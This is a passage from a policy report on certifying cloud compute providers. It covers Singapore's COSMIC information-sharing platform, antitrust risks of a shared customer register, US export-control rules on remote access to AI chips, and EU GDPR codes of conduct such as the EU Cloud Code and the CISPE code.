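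Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, worked with six large banks to develop COSMIC, a central platform where banks share information on suspicious customers. It opened on 1 April 2024, the day the law behind it took effect (Devaraj and Wong, 2024, *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, the law sets out when and how banks may share information, with safeguards for confidentiality and for legitimate customers, and sharing was voluntary at first. The platform initially covered misuse of trade finance, the financing of weapons proliferation, and misuse of companies, which is similar to the shell-company problem in compute.

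Fintech News Singapore reports that the participating banks have since filed additional reports of suspicious transactions and closed "a significant number" of suspicious accounts. According to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026), more major banks will join over the next two years and the platform will cover more kinds of crime. Singapore evidently considers the results good enough to expand the platform. COSMIC's effect is harder to judge because the banks might have caught some of these customers anyway, and a closed account does not prove that its holder did anything wrong.

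Neither scheme would transfer to compute without a major change. Under both, a bank shares information because a customer already looks suspicious. A compute order that is divided well looks ordinary to every provider, and looks suspicious only when someone adds up the parts. Compute providers would therefore have to report all large customers routinely, including honest ones, which is more intrusive and calls for stricter limits on who can see the data.

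### Antitrust law

Routine sharing also worries competition lawyers. If cloud companies know who rents from whom and how much, they can more easily divide up customers among themselves or avoid competing on price. A shared list of customers to refuse is risky too, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone can be an illegal boycott, and a refused customer would have a strong incentive to sue.

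Egan and Heim find some encouragement in cybersecurity, where the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have stated that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The precedent seems weaker than they imply, because a warning about malicious software reveals little about anyone's sales, while a record of a customer's compute reveals a rival's business in some detail.

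The register's design can reduce the risk. An independent operator would hold the data, no provider's sales staff would have access to it, and providers would get only the short answer described above. Each provider would decide for itself whether to accept the customer. The monitoring body could require proper checks without telling members whom to refuse.

Providers may still hesitate without some assurance from the government. Egan and Heim recommend that the Commerce Department work with the two antitrust agencies to publish guidance, and they mention legislation as another route. Guidance could come fairly quickly and would set out which arrangements the agencies do not intend to challenge. But it would not bind the courts, and customers or competitors could still bring private lawsuits. A statutory safe harbour could block those suits too, as long as the provider shared only the listed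 information for the listed purpose. Congress created a similar exemption from antitrust liability in 2015 for companies that exchange certain information about cyber threats. An American safe harbour would not protect providers under European competition law, so a register with members on both sides of the Atlantic would need advice or approval in both places.

### The case for a common body

The best reason for the industry to set up a common body is probably that customers can divide their purchases among providers. Competing auditors could handle most of the rest of a certification scheme, since each can check one provider's files against a published standard. But separate audits cannot identify a customer whose purchases are large only when added together across providers. Finding such a customer requires a single register, or several that can be searched together.

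The register would cover only members of the scheme, so it would miss any part of a customer's order placed with a provider that had not joined. It would also miss developers that owned their chips, unless the scheme covered internal use. Rahman recommends chip registries, along with rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A chip registry could reveal hardware outside the scheme. It would record who holds the chips but not who rents them, so the two registers would complement each other.

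A certification standard should require every certified provider to report to a shared register and to query it before accepting a large order. Without the register, a certificate would be much less useful, because a buyer or regulator might mistake it for assurance that no large customer had gone unnoticed. Providers could also run the register without awarding any certificates.

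## The legal duties a certificate would have to meet

US law affects compute providers mainly through rules on the chips they buy. Since November 2026, anyone who sells advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States has had to find out whom that data centre serves. A certificate would be most useful to a provider if it contained the information the seller needs.

### How export controls came to cover rented compute

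For years, renting a computer to a foreign company did not count as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took this position in an advisory opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

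The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have required American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to certify to the department every year that their procedures were up to date. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identification duty if it ran a good enough programme against abuse of its services. The department took comments until April 2024, but the administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule, and the proposal appears never to have become binding. The reporting duty depended on an executive order that was repealed the same month, while the identification duty rested on an order from 2021.

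Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security under the Data Center Validated End-User scheme, which the agency opened in autumn 2024. In return, exporters could ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of getting a licence for each sale, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The approval was much like a certificate with legal force, issued by the government.

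In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which built a worldwide licensing system around that scheme. The rule split the approval into two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while companies from most other countries needed approval for particular locations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A buyer of smaller quantities, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, needed no licence, but JD Supra notes that it first had to supply a certification (here, the buyer's own signed statement).

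Companies had until May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also issued new guidance on "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must investigate before shipping. One red flag, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), was supplying advanced chips to an IaaS provider that would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. BIS was concerned that such models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

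BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks a licence condition in January 2026. The rule opened a path for selling certain chips to China, and it requires the recipient to run "rigorous" checks meant to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the United States, but the condition on customer checks, as printed in the Federal Register, does not mention an outside assessor.

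The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS had lobbied for the bill, but in November it issued a rule without the new law.

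### The rule of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to change it. Its main new provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a company to have a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same applies to re-exporting the chips from one foreign country to another and transferring them within one. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the licence exceptions exporters usually rely on are not available.

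The provision covers any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is by far the most important of these. Sources disagree about the number of countries. A separate National Law Review article on the rule (2026) counts 22 besides Macau, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24. A certification standard should refer to the official list rather than copy it. The company's own location does not matter. In mid-2026, BIS had already confirmed the same for an older licence requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

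Customers from other countries can also bring a data centre under the rule. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the rule to a customer that trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. A provider can ask a German customer whether it is training a model for a company in Shenzhen, but will find it much harder to learn whether the customer later sells a finished model there, because the sale may come months after the customer stops renting.

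The 12 million units can be in one data centre or spread over several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. A cloud company therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer's computing over its own sites. If a customer rented sites from rival companies and connected them for a single training run, those sites might well count as linked too, though the providers might not know it.

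It is less clear whose compute a provider has to add together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests counting them all together. Katten writes of compute provided to "a" covered company and advises tracking it by customer group. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. Together they have about 15.8 million units, which is over the limit, but each has only about 1.6 million. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious provider would count all covered companies together, and so would have to ask even small customers about their owners.

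Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can have it without being certain. Sellers that ship without a licence must also tell the buyer that a later switch to covered use needs authorisation. Whoever holds the chips at the time of the switch must get that authorisation, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

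The rule also has some narrower provisions that affect customer checks:

- Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Counted from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale points out that BIS describes these existing services only as "significant" and does not define the word.
- Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt if the supplier files a report. According to Katten, the report must name the customer, the amount of compute and the checks that were done. Katten also warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption, since it says that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.
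- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter must send BIS monthly reports instead.

In the five countries, evidence of good customer checks might help an application, but probably not by much. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider the effect on US national security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. An individual data centre has no influence over its government's export controls.

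### What 12 million units amounts to

BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It would take 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to cross the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would also cross it, as would five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

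For a customer at the limit, the time needed to reach the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP follows from the same figures:

- Peak speed on 16-bit numbers: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- Time to reach 10²⁶ operations: about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years.

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time, to a little over five years. In a 90-day run with 16-bit numbers, the customer would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.3% of 10²⁶.

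So the limit is far too low to single out frontier training. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, 758 chips cost $17 million to $23 million a year, which many companies can afford. But a government that wants to stop Chinese developers from training models like DeepSeek's V3 abroad would need a limit of about this size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training V3 in 2024 with 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At that rate, 758 chips could train it in about five months. V3 was among the best openly available models of its day, though it is well behind the leading models now.

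The rule also depends on who rents the compute, not on whether they use it to train a model. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Norway to run a customer-service chatbot is over the limit. An American company that rents 100,000 there to train the largest model in the world is not covered, unless it is working for a Chinese company or providing models to one. To track frontier training as well, a certification scheme would need a second threshold, much higher and the same for customers of every nationality.

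The text of the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered the American companies that run such data centres. These companies still have to comply with US sanctions, which forbid them to serve blacklisted people and companies, but the November rule gives chip suppliers no reason to ask about these companies' customers. A certificate would therefore need some other use in this large part of the market.

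### Whether a certificate could satisfy Note 3

For a certification scheme, the most important part of the rule is Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), which explains how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. It requires the seller to keep records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including any direct or indirect ownership or control of those customers from the covered countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

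A data centre without good records therefore has nearly as much trouble buying chips as one with something to hide. This gives providers outside the United States a strong commercial reason to keep such records, although the duty formally falls on the seller.

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that a buyer's name, shipping address and signed statement about use may not satisfy Note 3, and that sellers may need reliable information about ownership, intended work and the infrastructure itself. An independent assessor could supply some of this information more convincingly than the data centre could. But an ordinary certificate covers only procedures, and a data centre with an excellent procedure for identifying Chinese owners could still have many Chinese-owned customers. Note 3 also requires facts about the data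 centre's current customers.

The certificate would therefore need to come with a dated report on the particular data centre.

| What the seller has to find out | What an assessor could report | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How the data centre checks its customers | Whether the procedures meet a published standard and staff followed them in a sample of cases | Staff may have become careless since the assessment |
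| Whether people or companies in covered countries own or control any customer | The number of such customers on a stated date | An owner is hiding behind someone else, or a customer has since been sold |
| How much compute those customers can use | Their combined total, compared with the data centre's allocation logs | New orders have arrived, or another site should count as linked |
| Whether other customers work for covered companies | Whether each large customer has signed a statement about this | The statement is false |
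| Whether the use might change later | Whether contracts ban covered use and resale, and let the provider suspend service | The provider does not notice the change |

A standard borrowed from banking would fall short on the ownership entry. A bank looks for owners of 25% or more, but none of the law firms' accounts gives a minimum percentage for Note 3. Holland & Knight reads the note as covering control as well as ownership, so a Chinese investor with a 15% stake and the right to appoint most of the board could matter. According to National Law Review, BIS says it aims to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

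Timing is also a difficulty, because the seller must lack knowledge when it ships the chips. If the assessor visited in March and the servers ship in December, the report misses nine months of new customers. Companies with SOC 2 reports on their information security have the same problem and usually solve it with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the report. A data centre could send its chip supplier a similar letter before each shipment, with an updated total for covered customers. The letter would again be the company's own statement, but it would cover only the months since the report.

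Even a recent report would not protect a seller that had other reasons for suspicion. BIS has long told exporters not to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning inconvenient facts. A seller that had read credible news reports of a data centre serving a Chinese AI company could not rely on the certificate alone when shipping to that data centre.

The rule does not seem to give certificates any formal standing. The summaries by Katten, Jones Day and National Law Review mention no provision under which a third party's certificate would satisfy Note 3 or protect a seller that relied on one. A certificate would be one piece of evidence, which BIS could later judge insufficient. Sellers might still value it, since a report by a competent outsider is better than a questionnaire the buyer filled in alone. A data centre that buys from several suppliers could also give them all the same report instead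 of showing them all its customer list.

BIS relies on private parties elsewhere in its rules. Approved chip-packaging companies can attest to the properties of a finished chip, and BIS publishes a list of the companies it accepts. The independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule have a similar role. BIS could in principle also publish a list of approved assessors for customer checks. The comparison is limited, however, because a data centre's customers change all the time, while a chip's properties stay the same after it is tested.

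Anyone who wants BIS to recognise certificates can submit a comment until mid-January 2027. Greenberg Traurig gives the deadline as 18 January and National Law Review gives 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. The most useful request might be for BIS to say what information it would consider "sufficient". Assessors could then base a standard on the answer, even if BIS never endorsed a particular certificate.

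### Reasons for caution about the rule

The rule could change, and a court could strike down part of it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had earlier said that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations and had then supported a bill to give it more power. The government also seems to have been divided, since BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The duty on chip sellers looks more likely to survive a legal challenge than the rest, because it covers shipments of a physical product, which BIS has always been able to license. The duty on a data centre that changes its customers years after the chips arrived is more open to challenge. Basing a certification standard entirely on section 744.24 would therefore be risky, but a provider would have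 little reason to regret collecting ownership records even if the section no longer applied.

BIS's reading of an older provision may make some providers reluctant to let an assessor in. Section 744.23 has restricted exports of advanced chips "for" a Chinese company since October 2023. BIS now maintains that this always covered chips in a foreign data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. Nvidia's demand that non-Chinese companies make up 51% of an operator's business fits this test. BIS says companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", though Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. The operator of a data centre in Johor whose main tenant in 2024 was Chinese might have followed what most lawyers then took to be the law, but its old contracts would now be evidence against it or its chip supplier. An assessor who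 examined only current customers would avoid this problem, but would also miss good evidence of how the provider behaved before it was under scrutiny.

### Duties outside the United States

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Although these figures would not identify customers, they would let an assessor check whether the chips in a provider's allocation logs add up to the number it imported. A shortfall would suggest that some customers were missing from the records.

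Other governments have a reason to follow. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that these countries could face consequences including import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports to them.

General laws also apply to these customers. British and EU financial sanctions extend to companies that a listed person owns or controls, so a provider in London or Frankfurt needs to check who owns and controls each customer, however small the order. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with their servers. The case concerned hardware, but it suggests that lying to a supplier about the real user can be a crime even where no law deals specifically with compute.

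China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing network access and some other online services. However, China's Data Security Law may hinder foreign checks, because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese parent company could cite this law as a reason to withhold ownership documents that might reach BIS. The data centre would then be unable to answer the seller's question, and having a good reason for not answering makes no difference under Note 3.

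European data protection law creates a milder version of the same conflict. A data centre in Finland that checks beneficial owners will hold their names, home addresses and passport numbers. The General Data Protection Regulation allows the data centre to collect only what it needs for a legitimate purpose, and sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU. The operator would take a legal risk by sending a full file on every owner to a chip seller in California, which might pass the files on to the US government. An assessor could read the files in Finland and tell the seller only how many customers had covered owners and how much compute they used. That would keep most of the personal data in Europe, provided BIS accepted the totals without asking for the names.

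## Codes of conduct and certification in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives industry two ways to regulate itself under public supervision. Under Articles 40 and 41, an association writes a code of conduct and an accredited private body monitors the companies that join. Under Articles 42 and 43, an accredited private body certifies that a company handles personal data according to approved criteria. Cloud providers have had working codes since 2021, so several years of results are available.

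The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a hospital stores patient records with a cloud company, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, a regulator that can investigate and fine controllers and processors. The authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance and gives opinions on matters that affect several countries.

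### Safe Harbor and the older codes

European data protection law provided for industry codes long before the GDPR, but companies made little use of them. Medzini (2021) traced their history in *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, using official papers, many of them leaked or obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, an association could submit a Europe-wide code to a committee of national regulators. The committee formally decided on only three. It approved a direct marketing code, treated an airline code as no more than a "suggested framework", and rejected a World Anti-Doping Agency standard. Medzini suggests that an approved code offered companies too little to be worth the effort.

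Under Safe Harbor, a US–EU arrangement that began in 2000, an American company could receive personal data from Europe if it publicly promised to follow seven privacy principles and certified to the US Department of Commerce every year that it was doing so. No outside assessor had to confirm this. If the promise was false, the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as a deceptive trade practice. Medzini cites a 2016 study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler of 249 privacy policies, in which almost all firms misrepresented their adherence, and blames poor monitoring and weak enforcement.

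In October 2015, the European Court of Justice struck down the European Commission decision on which Safe Harbor depended. The case mainly concerned American intelligence agencies' access to the data, so the Court might have struck down the decision even if every company had kept its promises. But the Court also considered self-certification, and accepted it only where someone can detect and punish violations in practice. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor and put stronger duties on companies, but the Court invalidated it in 2020.

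While EU governments were negotiating the GDPR, Germany proposed that private bodies monitor compliance with codes of conduct. Regulators would accredit these bodies and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. The governments then added similar provisions for certification. The European Parliament wanted regulators to issue the certificates themselves, after accredited auditors had assessed the company. The GDPR largely follows the governments' version, so a private body can now both assess a company and certify it.

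### How a code takes effect

Only an association or another body that represents controllers or processors can submit a code, not a single company. It must show that it represents the sector, for instance by citing the share of companies that might join. The EDPB sets out the procedure in *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019). The draft must define which activities and countries it covers, describe the consultation behind it and name a monitoring body. It must also do more than restate the law. Many drafts under the old directive failed because they did only that, and the EDPB now expects rules concrete enough to test.

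The association submits the draft to one data protection authority. If the code covers only one country, that authority decides alone. For a code that covers several countries, the authority:

1. notifies all the other authorities and asks for up to two volunteers to review the draft with it, who have 30 days to comment;
2. sends its draft approval to every authority concerned, which again has 30 days to respond;
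3. refers the case to the EDPB for an opinion;
4. makes the final decision in light of that opinion.

The European Commission may then declare the code generally valid throughout the EU. The process has no overall deadline, but the authority is expected to decide within a "reasonable period". The association should settle its questions before submitting, because the EDPB does not want the assessment to become a negotiation over the text. If the authority refuses, the association has to start again with a new submission.

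The authority also accredits the monitoring body, for that code only. The body must have expertise in the sector, a public complaints procedure and enough staff for the number and size of the members. It must be independent of the companies it monitors, but it can be a department or committee of the association if it has its own staff, management and budget, and if the association cannot punish it for its decisions. Its legal form must allow the authority to fine it.

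To join a code, a company must satisfy the monitoring body that it is eligible and can comply. For later checks, *Guidelines 1/2019* mention random or unannounced audits, annual inspections, regular reports and questionnaires. These are examples, so some codes may rely mostly on paperwork rather than surprise visits. When a member breaks the rules, the monitoring body must act immediately, with measures ranging from compulsory training and warnings to suspension and, finally, exclusion. It must tell the authority what it did and why.

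A monitoring body that fails in its duties can lose its accreditation, usually after a chance to correct the failure. If it was the code's only monitoring body, the code itself may be suspended or withdrawn, and companies that did nothing wrong would lose their status too. Medzini points out that the code does not have to end when the body loses its accreditation. But an authority might still hesitate to remove a weak monitoring body if hundreds of customers rely on the companies it has approved.

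### How certification differs

Anyone can own a certification scheme, including a commercial company. Either a data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) approves the criteria. If the EDPB approves them, the certificate can be called a "European Data Protection Seal". Each country chooses whether its data protection authority, its national accreditation body or both together will accredit certifiers. National accreditation bodies know more than data protection authorities about supervising certifiers. They apply ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products and services, and the data protection authority adds its own requirements.

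The applicant gives the certifier access to its processing activities and the information needed to assess them. The certifier must explain to the authority why it granted or withdrew a certificate. The authority can certify companies itself, withdraw a certificate, or order the certifier to withdraw or refuse one. The authority has no such power over membership of a code, which only the monitoring body can withdraw.

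| | Code of conduct | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write the rules | A body that represents the companies | Anyone |
| Who approves the rules | A data protection authority, after an EDPB opinion if the code covers several countries | A data protection authority or the EDPB |
| Who checks companies | An accredited monitoring body | An accredited certifier or the authority |
| How long accreditation lasts | Until the authority revokes it | Up to five years, renewable |
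| How long a company's status lasts | Until it leaves or the monitoring body excludes it | Up to three years, renewable |
| Who risks a fine for breaching duties under the scheme | The monitoring body | The certifier and the certified company |

The fines in the last row can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that breaks a code, however, can be fined only if the authority finds that it also broke the GDPR.

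That difference may help explain why certification started more slowly. When Medzini wrote in September 2021, the EDPB had registered three codes and no certification schemes. It has since registered some schemes, such as BC 5701, from the Dutch company Brand Compliance. The criteria of BC 5701 apply nationally, and companies cannot use it to justify sending data outside the EU.

### What adherence proves

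Adherence to an approved code is evidence that a company complies with the GDPR. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees", and a cloud provider can cite its adherence as part of those guarantees. A customer can also count the provider's adherence as a safeguard when assessing the risks of a project. A company outside the EU can receive personal data under a certification or a code with general validity if it makes binding commitments to follow the rules.

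Adherence to a code of conduct can be evidence that a company complies with the GDPR, but under *Guidelines 1/2019* it neither guarantees compliance nor protects the company from sanctions. A certified company also remains fully responsible for complying. The data protection authority can investigate a code member at any time and reach its own view. If it decides to fine the company, it must take adherence into account, but the GDPR sets no fixed reduction.

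A monitoring body therefore judges whether a company follows the code, while an authority judges whether it follows the law. A company could be removed from a code that demands more than the law does without having broken the law, or receive a large fine while its monitoring body still considered it compliant. Medzini argues that codes would stop working if authorities treated every breach of a code as a breach of the GDPR, because joining one would then add to a company's legal risk.

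### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct began in the Cloud Select Industry Group, which the European Commission had convened. The group handed the draft to a new organisation, SCOPE Europe, which planned to adapt it to the GDPR and resubmit it to regulators by the time the regulation took effect. The formal submission came in 2019. The EDPB gave a favourable opinion on 19 May 2021, and the Belgian authority approved the code the next day (Belgian Data Protection Authority, *The BE DPA approves its first European code of conduct*). It was the first code covering several countries to be approved under the GDPR.

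The code took years to draft, and approval then took another 17 to 29 months, depending on when in 2019 it was submitted. Neelie Kroes, a former European Commissioner who supported the code, told a conference that it had taken longer than she expected, according to Computer Weekly. She attributed part of the delay to the GDPR and to new security frameworks and certifications that the code had to incorporate.

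The current version of the *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, 2.11, dates from December 2020. EU Cloud CoC's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct Controls Catalogue*, a form for declaring services, still used that version in January 2026. Version 2.9 (2020), a draft from three months before version 2.11, breaks legal duties down into "controls" that an assessor can check, and matches these to articles of the GDPR and to international standards. For example, the provider must notify customers before a new subcontractor handles their data and give them at least one effective way to object.

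In that draft, the code applies only to business-to-business services for which the provider acts as a processor. Providers based anywhere in the world can choose which of their services to declare. A mark therefore applies to a named service, and the same company may sell other services that nobody has assessed.

SCOPE Europe is a subsidiary of SRIW, a German association for self-regulation in the information industry. The EDPB's register entry, *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, lists SCOPE Europe as the code's owner and monitoring body, and SCOPE Europe is also the code's secretariat. Member companies set the membership fees in a General Assembly, and the code's Steering Board appoints the monitoring body. The GDPR permits this arrangement if the people who do the monitoring are sufficiently separate from the others involved, and the Belgian data protection authority decided that they were. In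 2023 the Dutch authority accredited SCOPE Europe to monitor a second code, for smaller IT companies, according to SCOPE Europe's *4 years of accreditation*.

#### How SCOPE Europe assesses a service

SCOPE Europe's *Code Specific Procedures* (2021) describe an assessment based on evidence that the provider supplies. SCOPE Europe first establishes which service it is assessing, including its brand name, contract terms and technical version. It then selects controls that reflect the service's particular risks or seem likely to reveal wider problems. The provider normally has two weeks to answer a request, though SCOPE Europe can allow four, or longer before the first listing. SCOPE Europe then publishes a report on what it assessed and how.

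Later assessments also work by sampling. SCOPE Europe has to check every control within an "appropriate timeframe", which the procedures leave undefined, and it gives priority to controls that press reports or regulators' actions have cast doubt on. A provider can use existing certificates as support, but it has to identify the relevant passages of each audit, not just state that it has an ISO certificate. When evidence looks inconsistent or false, SCOPE Europe can demand confirmation from an independent report, according to *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, a verification report on the website of Deutsche Telekom's Open Telekom Cloud. The procedures mention no site visits, so a provider that submitted a consistent but incomplete set of documents might well pass.

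The code has three compliance levels, each with its own mark. According to JD Supra, they all impose the same requirements and differ only in the evidence behind them. At level 1, the provider supplies its own evidence. At level 2, outside audits cover some of the controls, and SCOPE Europe checks evidence for the rest. Level 3 requires outside audits of all the controls, which gives better proof of compliance that a customer could easily mistake for better data protection.

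An assessment under a code of conduct can rely heavily on earlier audits. Microsoft explains in *EU Cloud Code of Conduct* that it relied on three existing ISO certifications, for information security, privacy management and cloud privacy, and SCOPE Europe then placed Azure at level 2. This saves Microsoft from paying twice for the same work, but it means that SCOPE Europe's conclusion is only as reliable as the audits behind those certifications.

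#### Complaints

Anyone can complain about a listed service, including its competitors and the people whose data it holds. EU Cloud CoC's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that complaints are free unless they are excessive or abusive, and that complainants can remain anonymous. An anonymous complaint must be complete when it is submitted, because nobody can ask the complainant follow-up questions. SCOPE Europe will dismiss a complaint about an unlisted service or about conduct that the code does not cover.

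A panel of three normally decides from the complaint and the company's statement. If it upholds the complaint, the company pays the costs. Members can also complain about SCOPE Europe's own work. The code has a chapter on sanctions and notifying the data protection authority, and the GDPR requires the available measures to include suspension and exclusion.

### The CISPE code

CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers, wrote a narrower code for IaaS providers. It noted in its first code, published in 2016, that such a provider does not know whether its customers are processing personal data. CISPE submitted that code to regulators in March 2017. The EDPB considered a later version, CISPE's *Data Protection Code of Conduct for Cloud Infrastructure Service Providers* (2021), which dates from February of that year, and gave its opinion in May, more than four years after the first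 submission. The French authority then approved the code.

The code became stricter over time. In 2016, a provider could choose between certification by an independent auditor and self-declaration. Under the later rules, CISPE's *Public Register* lists a service that has only assessed itself as a "Candidate to the Code" for at most 12 months. To be listed as adherent, the service needs written confirmation from a monitoring body. The GDPR seems to have stopped providers from relying indefinitely on their own declarations, which Safe Harbor never did.

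CISPE also separated the author of the code from those who check compliance. The register lists three monitoring bodies: EY CertifyPoint, Bureau Veritas and LNE, a French testing laboratory. If one of them lost its accreditation, the others could continue monitoring, whereas the EU Cloud code depends on SCOPE Europe alone. But a provider that can choose among three monitoring bodies may look for the most lenient one, and keeping their judgments consistent takes more work.

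### The record since 2021

By May 2025, the EU Cloud code covered more than 1,700 services, according to EU Cloud CoC. One declaration can cover a family of services that share the same infrastructure and contract terms, so there are far fewer declarations than services. In November 2026, EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* contained 36 declarations from 23 companies, including ten from SAP. The list includes Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Amazon, a long-standing member of CISPE, or the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

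Of the 36 declarations, none is at level 1, 33 are at level 2, and three are at level 3. Two of the level 3 declarations are from Cisco and one is from the Austrian software company Fabasoft. So every company on the list already had some outside audits to draw on, and hardly any thought it worthwhile to have audits cover everything. The absence of level 1 declarations also suggests that the code has attracted companies with established compliance departments more than small firms that need guidance.

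The fees are low for companies of this size. SCOPE Europe's *EU Cloud CoC Pricelist* (2024) lists full membership at €15,000 a year, plus €4,000 for the first declaration of up to 15 related services and €3,000 for each annual renewal. A large company with one such declaration would pay €19,000 in the first year and €18,000 a year after that. A company with fewer than 50 employees can join without voting rights for €1,500 and would pay €5,500 in the first year. These totals exclude staff time and any outside audits, which may well cost more than the fees.

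Large families of services cost even less per service, since each additional five services cost €700 or less. In 2021, Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft's declaration covered 140 Azure services. At the 2024 prices, a first declaration of that size would cost at most €21,500, or about €150 per service. That is too little to pay for an in-depth examination of each service, so the assessment has to concentrate on what the services have in common.

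The same prices give a rough idea of SCOPE Europe's resources. If 36 declarations cover 1,700 services, renewals bring in between €220,000 and €340,000 a year, depending on how the services are spread across the declarations. SCOPE Europe also receives a collective payment from the code towards monitoring. Renewal fees on that scale would pay for only a few specialists, whose job includes checking some of the world's largest technology companies.

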